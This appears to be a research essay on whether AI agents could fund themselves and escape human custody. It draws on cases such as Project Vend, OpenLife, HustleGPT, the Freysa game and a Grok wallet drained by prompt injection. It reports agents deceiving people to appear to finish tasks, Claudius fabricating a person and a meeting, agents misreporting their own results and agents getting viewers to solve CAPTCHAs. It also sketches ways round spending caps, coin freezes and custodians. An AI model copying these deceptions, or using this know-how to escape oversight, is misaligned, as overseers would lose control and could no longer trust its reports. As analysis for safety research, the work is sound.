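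As in Karnofsky's takeover scenario, the company would pay for the computers without knowing what the agents were doing with them. If the agents escaped to a rented server, they would be harder for the company to investigate, but they would have to start paying their own bills. An agent that had never earned money might therefore be safest staying on the company's computers, even though the company could find it most easily there.

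### Agents built to pay for themselves

In early 2026, Sigil Wen released Automaton, free software for building agents that pay for their own computing. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), each agent gets a wallet and can pay with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The agent can rent servers, buy web addresses and pay for its language model without a person approving each purchase. It can also edit its own code and switch to a better model. It is meant to earn enough to cover its own running costs.

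There seems to be no public count of how many Automatons have lasted without top-ups. In a post by Tiphis, *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent called Fortune Cat claims to have run for more than 230 hours, or almost ten days, on Conway Cloud, a hosting service connected with Wen's project. Even if this is true, we can learn little from it without knowing how much money people gave the agent. If running it cost a dollar an hour, a $230 gift would cover 230 hours without the agent earning anything.

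More generally, suppose an agent starts with B dollars, costs c dollars a day and earns r dollars a day. If r is less than c, it lasts for

B / (c − r)

days. An agent that starts with $600 and costs $15 a day will last 40 days if it earns nothing. If it earns $1 a day, it will last 43 days. If it earns $14 a day, it will last 600 days. So an agent's lifetime says very little about its earnings until it gets close to breaking even, and the clearest sign that an agent supports itself is that it has spent much more than anyone has given it.

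OpenLife is more informative than Automaton because it reports where the money came from. Each of its six agents started with $600 and no assigned task. The system deducted the cost of every use of the language model, and an agent would stop if its balance reached zero. No agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. On 9 May the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day, and they were still paying it in mid-June, about twelve weeks into the experiment.

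People also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents, which weren't yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and partly to the internet, which offers agents almost no way to earn money.

At first, the software woke Sami every five minutes, and Sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and finding nothing to do. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval. A self-funding agent would have to be careful with this fix, because a longer interval could leave a warning from its host unnoticed for longer.

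The experiment also gives some evidence about whether the agents lacked the motive to survive. OpenLife is built on OpenClaw, an agent platform whose standard instructions tell the agent not to pursue self-preservation or gather resources. In late April the researchers removed that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The agents began doing far more on their own initiative, but still didn't earn enough to live on. Other things changed around the same time, so Masumori and colleagues can't say how much of the new activity came from the new instructions. Telling these agents to stay alive doesn't seem to have been enough to make them able to.

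They also saw no agent try to seize resources or escape, but caution that the agents were too well contained for this to guarantee safety.

On day 85, a stranger bought a book of Sami's essays for $5. The researchers count this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. The $5 would pay for eight hours of operation at $15 a day.

In samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, Sami reports earning $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client. Masumori and colleagues don't count that job as independent income, perhaps because someone on the project helped to arrange it. The $2,370 spending figure is doubtful. It is exactly 79 times Sami's stated daily budget of $30, so Sami probably multiplied the two numbers without checking its bills. By the researchers' figures, Sami could have spent at most about $1,140 by then, from the original $600 and 36 days of allowance.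 Even if the $50 counts and the lower spending figure is right, Sami covered less than 5% of its costs.

The same post describes how often an agent can lose accounts while its server keeps running. Two writing sites banned or suspended Sami without explanation, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids. Sami partly replaced what it had lost by writing on other sites, but they didn't bring in any money.

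A much more impressive version of the story circulated in August. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays a claim that the researchers walked away, five of the agents ran out of money and shut down, and Sami now supports itself. Enterprise DNA warns that the claim comes from a single thread on X. It conflicts with the researchers' account, in which people stayed closely involved and all six agents were running on an allowance in mid-June. Sami's situation could have changed over the summer, but it would have had to go from selling one $5 book in 85 days to earning $15 a day. More likely, someone left the allowance out of the story.

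### Whether agents are reliable enough to last

An agent with enough money and a good escape plan might still destroy itself by mistake. Qu and colleagues consider reliability over long periods a central obstacle, because agents build on their own earlier output. An agent that records the wrong renewal date for its server may plan around that date for months.

Very small error rates matter over a year. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake it can't recover from on its own, about half of such agents will fail within 69 days, and only about 3% will last a year. If the daily chance is 0.1%, about 69% will last a year. A sponsor can tolerate the higher rate because they can restart the agent after each mistake.

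Spare copies could do some of that person's work. Suppose two copies each have a 1% chance of failing on any day, and a surviving copy can always restore the other by the next day. Both will fail on the same day once in 10,000 days on average, so the pair has a 96% chance of lasting a year. But this assumes that the copies fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same payment and the agent forgets to make it, both will fail together.

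Recent evidence weakens the argument that agents can't stay on task for long enough. AISI found that the best models almost never completed software tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, but succeeded over 40% of the time by mid-2025. By early 2026, according to METR, agents were completing some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Progress on these projects was easy to check, as it is for much of the work of staying online. An agent can check whether a server is responding, for example, or whether a backup opens.

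METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary will do. An agent needs those skills to guess which host is about to ban it, or to decide when to move. Masumori and colleagues noticed a related weakness in OpenLife. A model that could competently solve problems it was given was much worse at finding the problems it needed to solve to stay in operation.

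A developer could partly overcome this weakness by giving the agent a list of maintenance jobs at the start. Masumori and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which one layer of the system chooses concrete tasks and another carries them out. This would help with predictable problems such as renewals and backups, but less with a host that changes its rules to get rid of agents.

METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely used deception to finish them or to appear to have finished them. When an agent works for a company, this harms the company, but an agent without a sponsor would harm itself. If it falsely recorded that it had tested its backup, it might not find out whether the backup worked until its server was gone.

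## Independence from human custodians

A removal test measures an agent's independence better than the number of decisions it makes by itself. The test is what the agent could still do if every person who holds a key, account, lease or password for it withdrew that access. The number of decisions is a weaker measure because an agent can make thousands of them and still lose everything when one person cancels a card.

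Luna chooses what Andon Market sells and what it charges. But if Andon Labs withdrew, the shop would have no lease, no bank account and no staff, since the company is the staff's legal employer. Luna would stop running too, because Andon Labs pays for its model. Truth Terminal had millions of dollars in coins, but without Ayrey it would have had nobody to sign its transactions.

The test leaves in place anyone who sells to the public on ordinary terms. A human shopkeeper depends on an electricity company, but that company is not her custodian. A host that rents servers to any paying customer is likewise a supplier, although it can still shut an agent down.

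The test is also fairly mild, because the people in it only stop helping the agent. A developer who kept a copy of the agent's key could instead empty its wallet, so several people might still be able to stop an agent that needs nobody's help.

### Degrees of custody

The table runs from the least independent arrangement to the most.

| Arrangement | What the agent would have left if people withdrew | Cases |
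|---|---|---|
| A person carries out the model's advice | Advice that nobody follows | The 2023 GPT-4 experiments, Truth Terminal |
| A person approves each payment | Requests that nobody approves | Luna's larger purchases |
| The agent spends within a limit | Nothing, once the owner cancels the card or permission | Luna's routine orders |
| Only the agent holds the key | Money it can spend while its server stays on | The aim of Automaton |
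| Only the agent holds the key, and nobody can stop its host | A working agent with money | None in the record |

The biggest technical change comes when an agent gets sole control of a private key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works, distinguishes "delegated execution" from "autonomous signing". A web service can cancel an access code it has issued, but nobody can revoke a private key, and anyone who has it can spend the funds.

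We can't tell whether an Automaton agent controls its money or merely has permission to use it unless we know whether the person who installed the agent kept a copy of its key.

Some wallets split control of the key, for example by requiring two parts out of three to spend. If the agent has one part and its sponsor has the other two, one of them kept in a safe, the sponsor can spend without the agent, but the agent can't spend without the sponsor. If the agent took the part in the safe, their positions would be reversed.

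An agent logged in to a customer's bank account may have no spending limit except the balance. But the customer and the bank can each end its access, so it is no more independent than an agent with a company card.

An AI that spread across stolen computers doesn't fit the table, because no single owner could stop it but it might have no money. In the table, an agent gets control of its money before its machines. That order is reasonable for an agent that earns money, but not for one that steals computing power.

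### A hundred dollars for GPT-4

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100. Its only goal was to make as much money as possible from this, as fast as possible, without doing anything illegal. In the instructions, which Mollman (2023) gives in full in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*, Fall promised to do everything the model said except manual labour.

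GPT-4 proposed a website about eco-friendly products that would earn a commission when readers bought them. Fall (2023) wrote that the first web address GPT-4 suggested was over budget, so they settled on GreenGadgetGuru.com. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, the address cost $8.16 and hosting cost $29, and GPT-4 told Fall to spend another $40 on advertising, which would have left about $23. GPT-4 also designed the site, wrote prompts for a logo and drafted a blog post, while Fall did everything that required an account or a card.

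Other people soon put in far more money than the business was making. After four days, Fall said that backers had contributed about $7,800, and by 22 March he said that the site had earned $130. According to The Hustle, the contributions probably depended on the publicity. Fall's Twitter following had grown from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000.

Even the $130 is doubtful. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, found no advertisements or commission links on the site. It had Latin placeholder text instead of articles and used the same green shirt to illustrate every product category. When she asked Fall about the site's condition, he called it an "AI directed website moving at human speed".

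On 12 April, Fall announced that he would put his other work ahead of the project, and the site later disappeared. GPT-4 had been free to give almost any legal instruction, but it could do nothing once Fall stopped carrying out its instructions.

In a similar experiment, a man named Mankind followed GPT-4's advice to create a memecoin, starting with $69 and later paying another $500 to launch it. But he did more than carry out GPT-4's instructions. Fortune (2023) reports that GPT-4 suggested he spend years learning the necessary programming language. Mankind asked it to write the code instead, and people on Twitter helped him with the errors.

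These experiments are poor evidence of what agents can do now, because the models had no accounts or means of payment of their own. They are more useful as evidence of what people will do for a model, since two online groups for people who wanted to build AI-led businesses, one of them Fall's, attracted about 5,200 and 3,500 members.

### Charity and T-shirts in the AI Village

The AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents work side by side, gave each agent its own computer, so the agents could do much of what Fall had done for GPT-4. The project grew out of a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give 100 agents a computer each and stream what they did. It began in 2025 with four agents, which worked about two hours a day for 30 days to raise money for a charity of their choice.

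AI agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first page on JustGiving, a site that collects donations for charities, ran a Twitter account, and sent a press release. The agents never held the money themselves, so they showed that they could persuade people to give, but not that they could look after funds.

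People also did a lot to keep the drive going. Staff at AI Digest replaced weaker models with newer ones and urged the agents to stop writing so many reports. Visitors gave the agents advice in a public chat and sometimes distracted them with games. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank a donor at an email address it had made up, a person had to explain why the message wouldn't go through. The agents also ran into websites' measures against bots. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and the Claude agents refused to tick a box stating "I am not a robot".

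AI Digest repeated the charity drive in 2026 with much stronger models and closed the chat to humans. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025. The agents also did most of their promotion on sites for other AIs. On one of these sites, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

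The agents' income fell by three-quarters after they lost their human helpers. Losing the helpers may partly explain the drop, but an AI fundraiser was also less of a novelty by then, and the charity was different.

Between the two drives, in the summer of 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from their own merchandise shops. They mostly used Printful, a company that prints and ships each item after a customer orders it. The organiser's final count, in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), was:

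| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Together the agents made a profit of $255 on sales of $979. The profit figure comes from their Printful accounts, so it apparently leaves out the cost of the models and the staff's time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the agents had the organiser's personal details for steps that required a human identity. Two of the agents asked viewers to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and viewers did. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* also describes Opus struggling for more than 75 minutes to open its shop, until a viewer told it that the shop's name was too long. Later, staff restarted Gemini's computer after working out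 that the agent had been clicking in the wrong places.

Most of this help took a person a few minutes. By the removal test, it can still matter a great deal, because an agent that can't get past a sign-up page can't open a shop.

### Why outsiders can't check

The agents' own reports of the contest were unreliable. Opus believed that it had far more than 24 orders, and o3 believed that it had none. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that technical faults had left it unable to act, but the human editors added that most of these were its own mistakes and that its shop had opened 13 days before the end. According to a summary written by another AI, Gemini never listed a product. The organiser could settle the matter by opening the agents' accounts, but a reader couldn't.

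During the 2026 charity drive, gemini-3-1-pro wrote a post for other programmers, *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, describing the agents as working "entirely on our own". That is fair if it means nobody was advising them in the chat. But AI Digest chose the models and ran the project, and readers can't tell from the post what else people did.

Anyone can inspect the transactions on a blockchain, but a transaction shows that someone used the right key, not who used it. The record would look the same whether the agent, its developer or a thief signed it.

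Special hardware can provide better evidence. Some processors have a sealed area that can issue a certificate showing which program is running inside it. Allen and colleagues explain that the certificate is useful only to someone who knows what that program does, and many developers keep their code secret. One proposed solution is to have a language model inspect the code inside the sealed area and publish its findings without revealing the code. A developer might still be able to write code that fools the model. The certificate also doesn't show whether someone is sending the agent advice or paying for its server.

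People also have reasons to exaggerate an agent's independence, so some claims of autonomy will be false. Fall became famous because an AI seemed to be in charge, and GOAT's price fell when buyers suspected that a person had written one of Truth Terminal's posts. An agent running without permission would have the opposite incentive. It would probably pretend to be a person, and may look like an ordinary customer.

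An agent that fails when someone withdraws their help was depending on that person. Proving that an agent is independent is much harder, because it requires ruling out every hidden helper.

### What a wallet changes

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this among the common misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency. They explain that AI researchers usually call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns, while blockchain developers usually mean that nobody can tamper with a program or shut it down.

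Current agents have much of the first kind of autonomy, and a wallet adds nothing to it. A wallet doesn't provide the second kind either, because whoever runs the agent's server can still switch the agent off. It does provide automation, meaning that the agent can pay for things without a person approving each payment, but an ordinary bank can offer that too.

This reply to the companies is correct, but a wallet can still remove one custodian. If only the agent has the key, no bank can close its account and no sponsor can take the money back. An agent that also had somewhere to run its code would be much harder to stop if it had a wallet than if it had a company card. Allen and colleagues themselves include access to wallets when they describe "unstoppable" agents.

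How much a wallet frees an agent from human custodians depends partly on what is in it. Many agent payments use stablecoins, because an agent needs money that will still cover its server bill next week. But Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known stablecoins, can freeze them and do so to enforce sanctions. An agent whose stablecoins were frozen would still have its private key, but it couldn't move the coins, because the issuer controls the program that records who owns them.

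An issuer can freeze an agent's coins only if it knows which wallet to target and has a reason to act. An agent could make this harder by spreading its money across many wallets. It could also hold Bitcoin, which has no issuer, but then the value of its savings would change with the price. If it had saved a year's running costs in Bitcoin and the price halved, it would have enough for six months.

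Identity checks are a problem when an agent needs ordinary money or an ordinary account. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that before an agent can use traditional finance, someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable for the agent's actions. Crypto services often let software trade without these steps, so Gong expects agents to experiment there first. Gong still treats a person or institution as legally responsible for what the agent does.

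In the United States, financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earned cryptocurrency and spent it directly on computing might never need to make that exchange. Some purchases of this kind are already possible. Qu and colleagues mention OpenRouter, which sells access to language models and accepts cryptocurrency. An agent that wanted to run a shop would face identity checks much sooner, since most landlords and employees expect to be paid in dollars.

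It isn't clear what the authorities would do about an agent with no human directing it. They normally look for the operator of a service, and Allen and colleagues point out that there might not be one. They could still ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's money or a hosting company to close its account, but this would work only if the agent used a company that would cooperate.

### New ways for agents to pay

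Several new systems make it easier for agents to buy things. One of them, x402, is named after the web's old error code 402, "Payment Required". The web's designers had imagined browsers paying small sums for pages, but this never caught on because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents.

An agent can decide almost instantly whether to pay for something. With the x402 payment protocol, it requests a resource from a website, such as a data set, and the site returns a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and the site sends the data. The agent doesn't need a credit card, and its owner can set a general policy instead of approving each purchase.

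x402 would let an agent buy a service from a company it had never dealt with, which could be useful if its usual supplier cut it off. But x402 doesn't put money in the agent's wallet. It also doesn't stop an issuer from freezing the coins or a host from switching off the server.

Google's AP2 payment system ties the agent more closely to a person. The user signs a digital mandate describing what the agent may buy, and a merchant can check it. Ordinary card payments by agents work similarly. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* describes the need for stored credentials and delegated authorization, which in practice means using someone's saved card with their permission. If that person withdraws permission, the agent can't pay.

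Some "agent wallets" give the agent its own key, while others are programs that enforce an owner's rules, such as a maximum payment or a daily limit. Gong argues that agents are most useful in finance when rules like these limit their autonomy, because people can then safely delegate more to them.

A spending cap can greatly reduce what an agent can do with a fortune. An agent with $1 million and a limit of $50 a day would need almost 55 years to spend it all. But an agent that can pay anyone might get around the cap by sending $50 a day to a second wallet that has no cap, which would hold more than $18,000 after a year. The owner could prevent this by allowing payments only to approved sellers, although the agent would then be less useful for finding new ones.

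### A willing custodian

The removal test may be too strict, since an AI doesn't need to operate without people if it can find some who will act on its behalf. A human helper could pass identity checks, open a bank account, sign a lease and restart a server, which would get an agent past most of the obstacles described here.

Such a person may not be hard to find. Fall told GPT-4, "I will do everything you say," though he ruled out illegal acts and manual labour. Agents in the AI Village asked viewers to solve puzzles meant to keep bots out, and the viewers did. But enthusiasm can fade, as Fall's did within a month, so an AI that relied on volunteers would need several of them and a way to replace those who lost interest.

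An AI could also deceive its helpers. Someone who believed they had a remote job with an ordinary company might open accounts for their manager without learning that the manager was an AI. The deception would probably be easier to maintain for a single task than for years, because a long-term employee has more chances to notice something odd.

An AI that paid a human custodian to hold its money would risk theft. If it paid $500 a month, a custodian who stole $5,000 would gain ten months' pay. A custodian who stole $1 million would gain about 167 years' pay, and few people would be loyal enough to resist. The AI could divide the million among 100 custodians, with $10,000 each, but their wages would total $50,000 a month and use up the whole sum in 20 months.

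Companies also risk theft by the people who handle their money, but they can take a thief to court, which a rogue AI couldn't easily do. Criminal groups manage without courts, so the problem can be solved, but it gets worse as the AI gets richer. Investigators can also question and arrest human helpers. A human custodian is therefore most useful to an AI that needs only modest sums, or to one with followers who share its aims.

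This objection weakens F2, because an AI with loyal helpers wouldn't have to escape human custody. It also makes F1 less reassuring. F1 is true, since every well-documented case involved human custody, but it supports the argument from failure only if the custodians would stop a dangerous agent. Andon Labs probably would, since its staff watch Luna and intervene when it gets employment law wrong. It is less clear that Fall would have, since he had promised to follow the agent's instructions and ended the project because he was busy.

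Luna and HustleGPT get the same result on the removal test, because neither could do anything once its people withdrew. In the argument from failure, premise F1 should cover only custodians who understand what an agent is doing and are prepared to refuse it. By that standard, the shops still support F1, but the GPT-4 experiments don't.

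## Resistance to manipulation and error

Nobody could stop an agent with sole control of its wallet from giving the money away. Someone might talk the agent out of its money or hack into its systems, or the agent might lose the money through its own mistakes. Premise F1, that agents are easy to cheat, is mainly about persuasion, but the other risks need different remedies. Better judgement would help against persuasion, better security would help against hacking, and better memory and tools would prevent many of the mistakes, such as Luna's muddled staff schedule.

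### Project Vend's first shop

Project Vend began in spring 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent named Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

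Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. According to Anthropic, it refused orders for sensitive items and wouldn't explain how to make harmful substances. It was much worse at haggling. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes and then lowering prices it had already quoted. A few got things for free, including a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, so it was cutting the price for nearly all of them. If the shop bought an item for $8 and sold it for $10, the discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

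Claudius also lost money without anyone persuading it to. It priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up, much as Truth Terminal had made up a wallet address the year before.

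On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that Sarah didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

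Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met with security and been told the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, but Claudius went back to normal afterwards. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The episode did little damage because the people around Claudius knew that Sarah wasn't real. An agent working alone would have had only its notes to check, and those included the invented meeting.

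### A better shop with the same weakness

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

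Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for special deals. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Seymour was poorly placed to catch Claudius's mistakes.

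A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, stress balls and other merchandise, many of which sold at a decent profit. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* dates the steady weekly profits to October 2025.

Employees could still fool the agents. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the boss's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that a man named Mihir was the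 company's actual chief executive, and the project's organisers had to take back control.

### The newsroom machine

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. In an account republished by To Vima, the reporter Joanna Stern says the first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

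One person spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a day of free goods. A colleague then invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

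After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. That version refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and fake board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs think the agents may have lost track of their instructions as the conversation grew too long for the model to handle well. Logan Graham of Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than the ones the public uses. So the newsroom may have had an easier target than an ordinary Claude user would, but the same general design was earning steady profits in Anthropic's offices at the time.

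### Whether the model or the structure deserves the credit

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the shop's recovery. Anthropic credits much of it to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering, instead of guessing as before. This made prices higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic.

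Anthropic says it also helped that employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. This may have mattered a lot, because in the newsroom a newer model, a supervisor and better tools were not enough against 70 new customers who enjoyed fooling the shop. The second version did hold out for a while, and customers needed forged documents to defeat it.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a file or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In its tests, rewriting the agents' instructions to make the agents more careful cut the average success rate of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also made some models worse at their ordinary work. Separate programs meant to detect dangerous content helped much less.

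Structure therefore seems to account for much of the improvement in ordinary trading, and it can help a good deal against attackers. This slightly weakens the argument from failure, since an agent could write checklists for itself. But at Anthropic, people noticed the problems and designed the remedy, and OpenLife's agents were weak at noticing problems.

### Four emptied wallets

Crypto agents have lost larger sums than the shops have, but the best-known loss happened in a game that the agent was supposed to lose eventually. In November 2024, people could pay to send messages to Freysa, an agent with a pot of cryptocurrency, and try to persuade it to hand over the money. The price of a message rose as the game went on. Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could read Freysa's instructions and source code.

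The AI agent Freysa withheld its prize through 481 messages and released it on the 482nd. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* explains that the winner told Freysa that its command for releasing the prize was also needed to accept incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa used the command to accept the donation and paid out $47,316. Its failure rate was only about 0.2% per message, but that is too high when a single failure empties the wallet.

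AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 units of the cryptocurrency ether in March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes its maintainer as saying that an intruder had accessed its control panel and that nobody had manipulated the agent. The same article suggests that the attacker may have manipulated the bot through social-media posts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* supports the maintainer's version, reporting that the intruder queued two fraudulent instructions in the control panel. If that's right, AIXBT followed instructions that appeared to come from its operator, so better judgement might not have prevented the loss, though better security on the control panel would have.

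The trading agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its memecoin holdings without being hacked. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched it in February 2026 with $50,000 and the goal of making $1 million. Strangers created a memecoin in its honour and gave it 5% of the supply. A few days later, a user on X asked it for four units of Solana's currency, claiming that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send him about $300 worth of its memecoin but sent all 53 million coins.

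In SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash explains that the agent's software crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash prevented the agent from saving its recent memory. After restarting, the agent still had its personality and long-term notes but no record of the gift of coins. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, and treated the whole balance as the new purchase. The story about the uncle may have been a scam, but it could explain only $300 of the loss, and the rest was the agent's own mistake.

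SolanaFloor values the coins at $441,000 and ForkLog at about $250,000. The man who received them sold them within fifteen minutes for only around $40,000 because there weren't enough buyers. The agent could have raised roughly the same amount by selling in a hurry, so $40,000 is a better measure of the loss. The publicity then brought in trading fees that reportedly lifted the wallet's value above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. An agent trying to stay hidden couldn't count on publicity to make up its losses.

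The most recent of these cases involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankrbot, which carries out crypto transactions that people request in posts on X, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, someone sent Grok a message in Morse code on 4 May 2026. Grok translated it into a public post telling Bankrbot to send 3 billion coins to the attacker, and Bankrbot sent them. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at between $150,000 and $200,000.

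BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account controlled it entirely. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could therefore spend the money, and the attacker did so without using the private key. About 80% of the stolen money was later returned.

### Do more capable models resist better?

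AISI found almost no link between how capable models are and how hard they are to fool, so these losses may not fall as models improve. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, including rules against illicit financial actions. When the organisers reused the best attacks, most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Many of the rules did not concern the agent's money, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether attackers could empty an agent's wallet.

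Two tests from 2026 give similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports another competition, with 13 models. The correlation between a model's GPQA score and the attackers' success rate was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to fool. But if there were no link, a correlation that large would still appear by chance about 30% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 among 19 models, using a different measure of capability. The squares of these correlations, about 0.10 and 0.08, are close to AISI's figure. The tests cover many of the same model families, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it does suggest that any general link is weak.

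Who trained the model seems to matter more. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect attacks in a set of legal tasks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 58.1% against GPT-5.4 and 66.2% against GPT-5.2. A weaker open model did better than either GPT model, with attacks succeeding 30.9% of the time, because it often missed the planted instructions.

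AISI attributes most of the differences in safeguards to how much effort companies put into them. If so, resistance can improve quickly when a developer works on it. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had already worked on at least one model succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

This undermines a simple version of premise P2, in which every shortfall shrinks as models become more capable. The argument from failure still doesn't hold, because the best-defended models of early 2026 were already much harder to fool than the worst-defended, and stronger models have come out since.

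### How long an agent would stay solvent

Suppose an agent has a chance p of losing everything in any given month, and that the months are independent. The chance that it is still solvent after n months is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Monthly chance of total loss | Solvent after one year | Solvent after two years | Solvent after 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 0.6% |
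| 2% | 78% | 62% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 94% | 89% | 61% |

An agent that started with $10,000 and doubled its money every six months would need about 100 months to reach a billion dollars. With a 10% monthly risk of total loss, about one such agent in 38,000 would last that long. An agent that only had to pay its server bill could tolerate a higher risk, particularly if someone was willing to restart it.

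The competition results allow a rough estimate of p. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from its user. An agent without a user loses its money either way, so the better figure is how often agents took the harmful action at all. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, this was between 1% and 3% of attempts.

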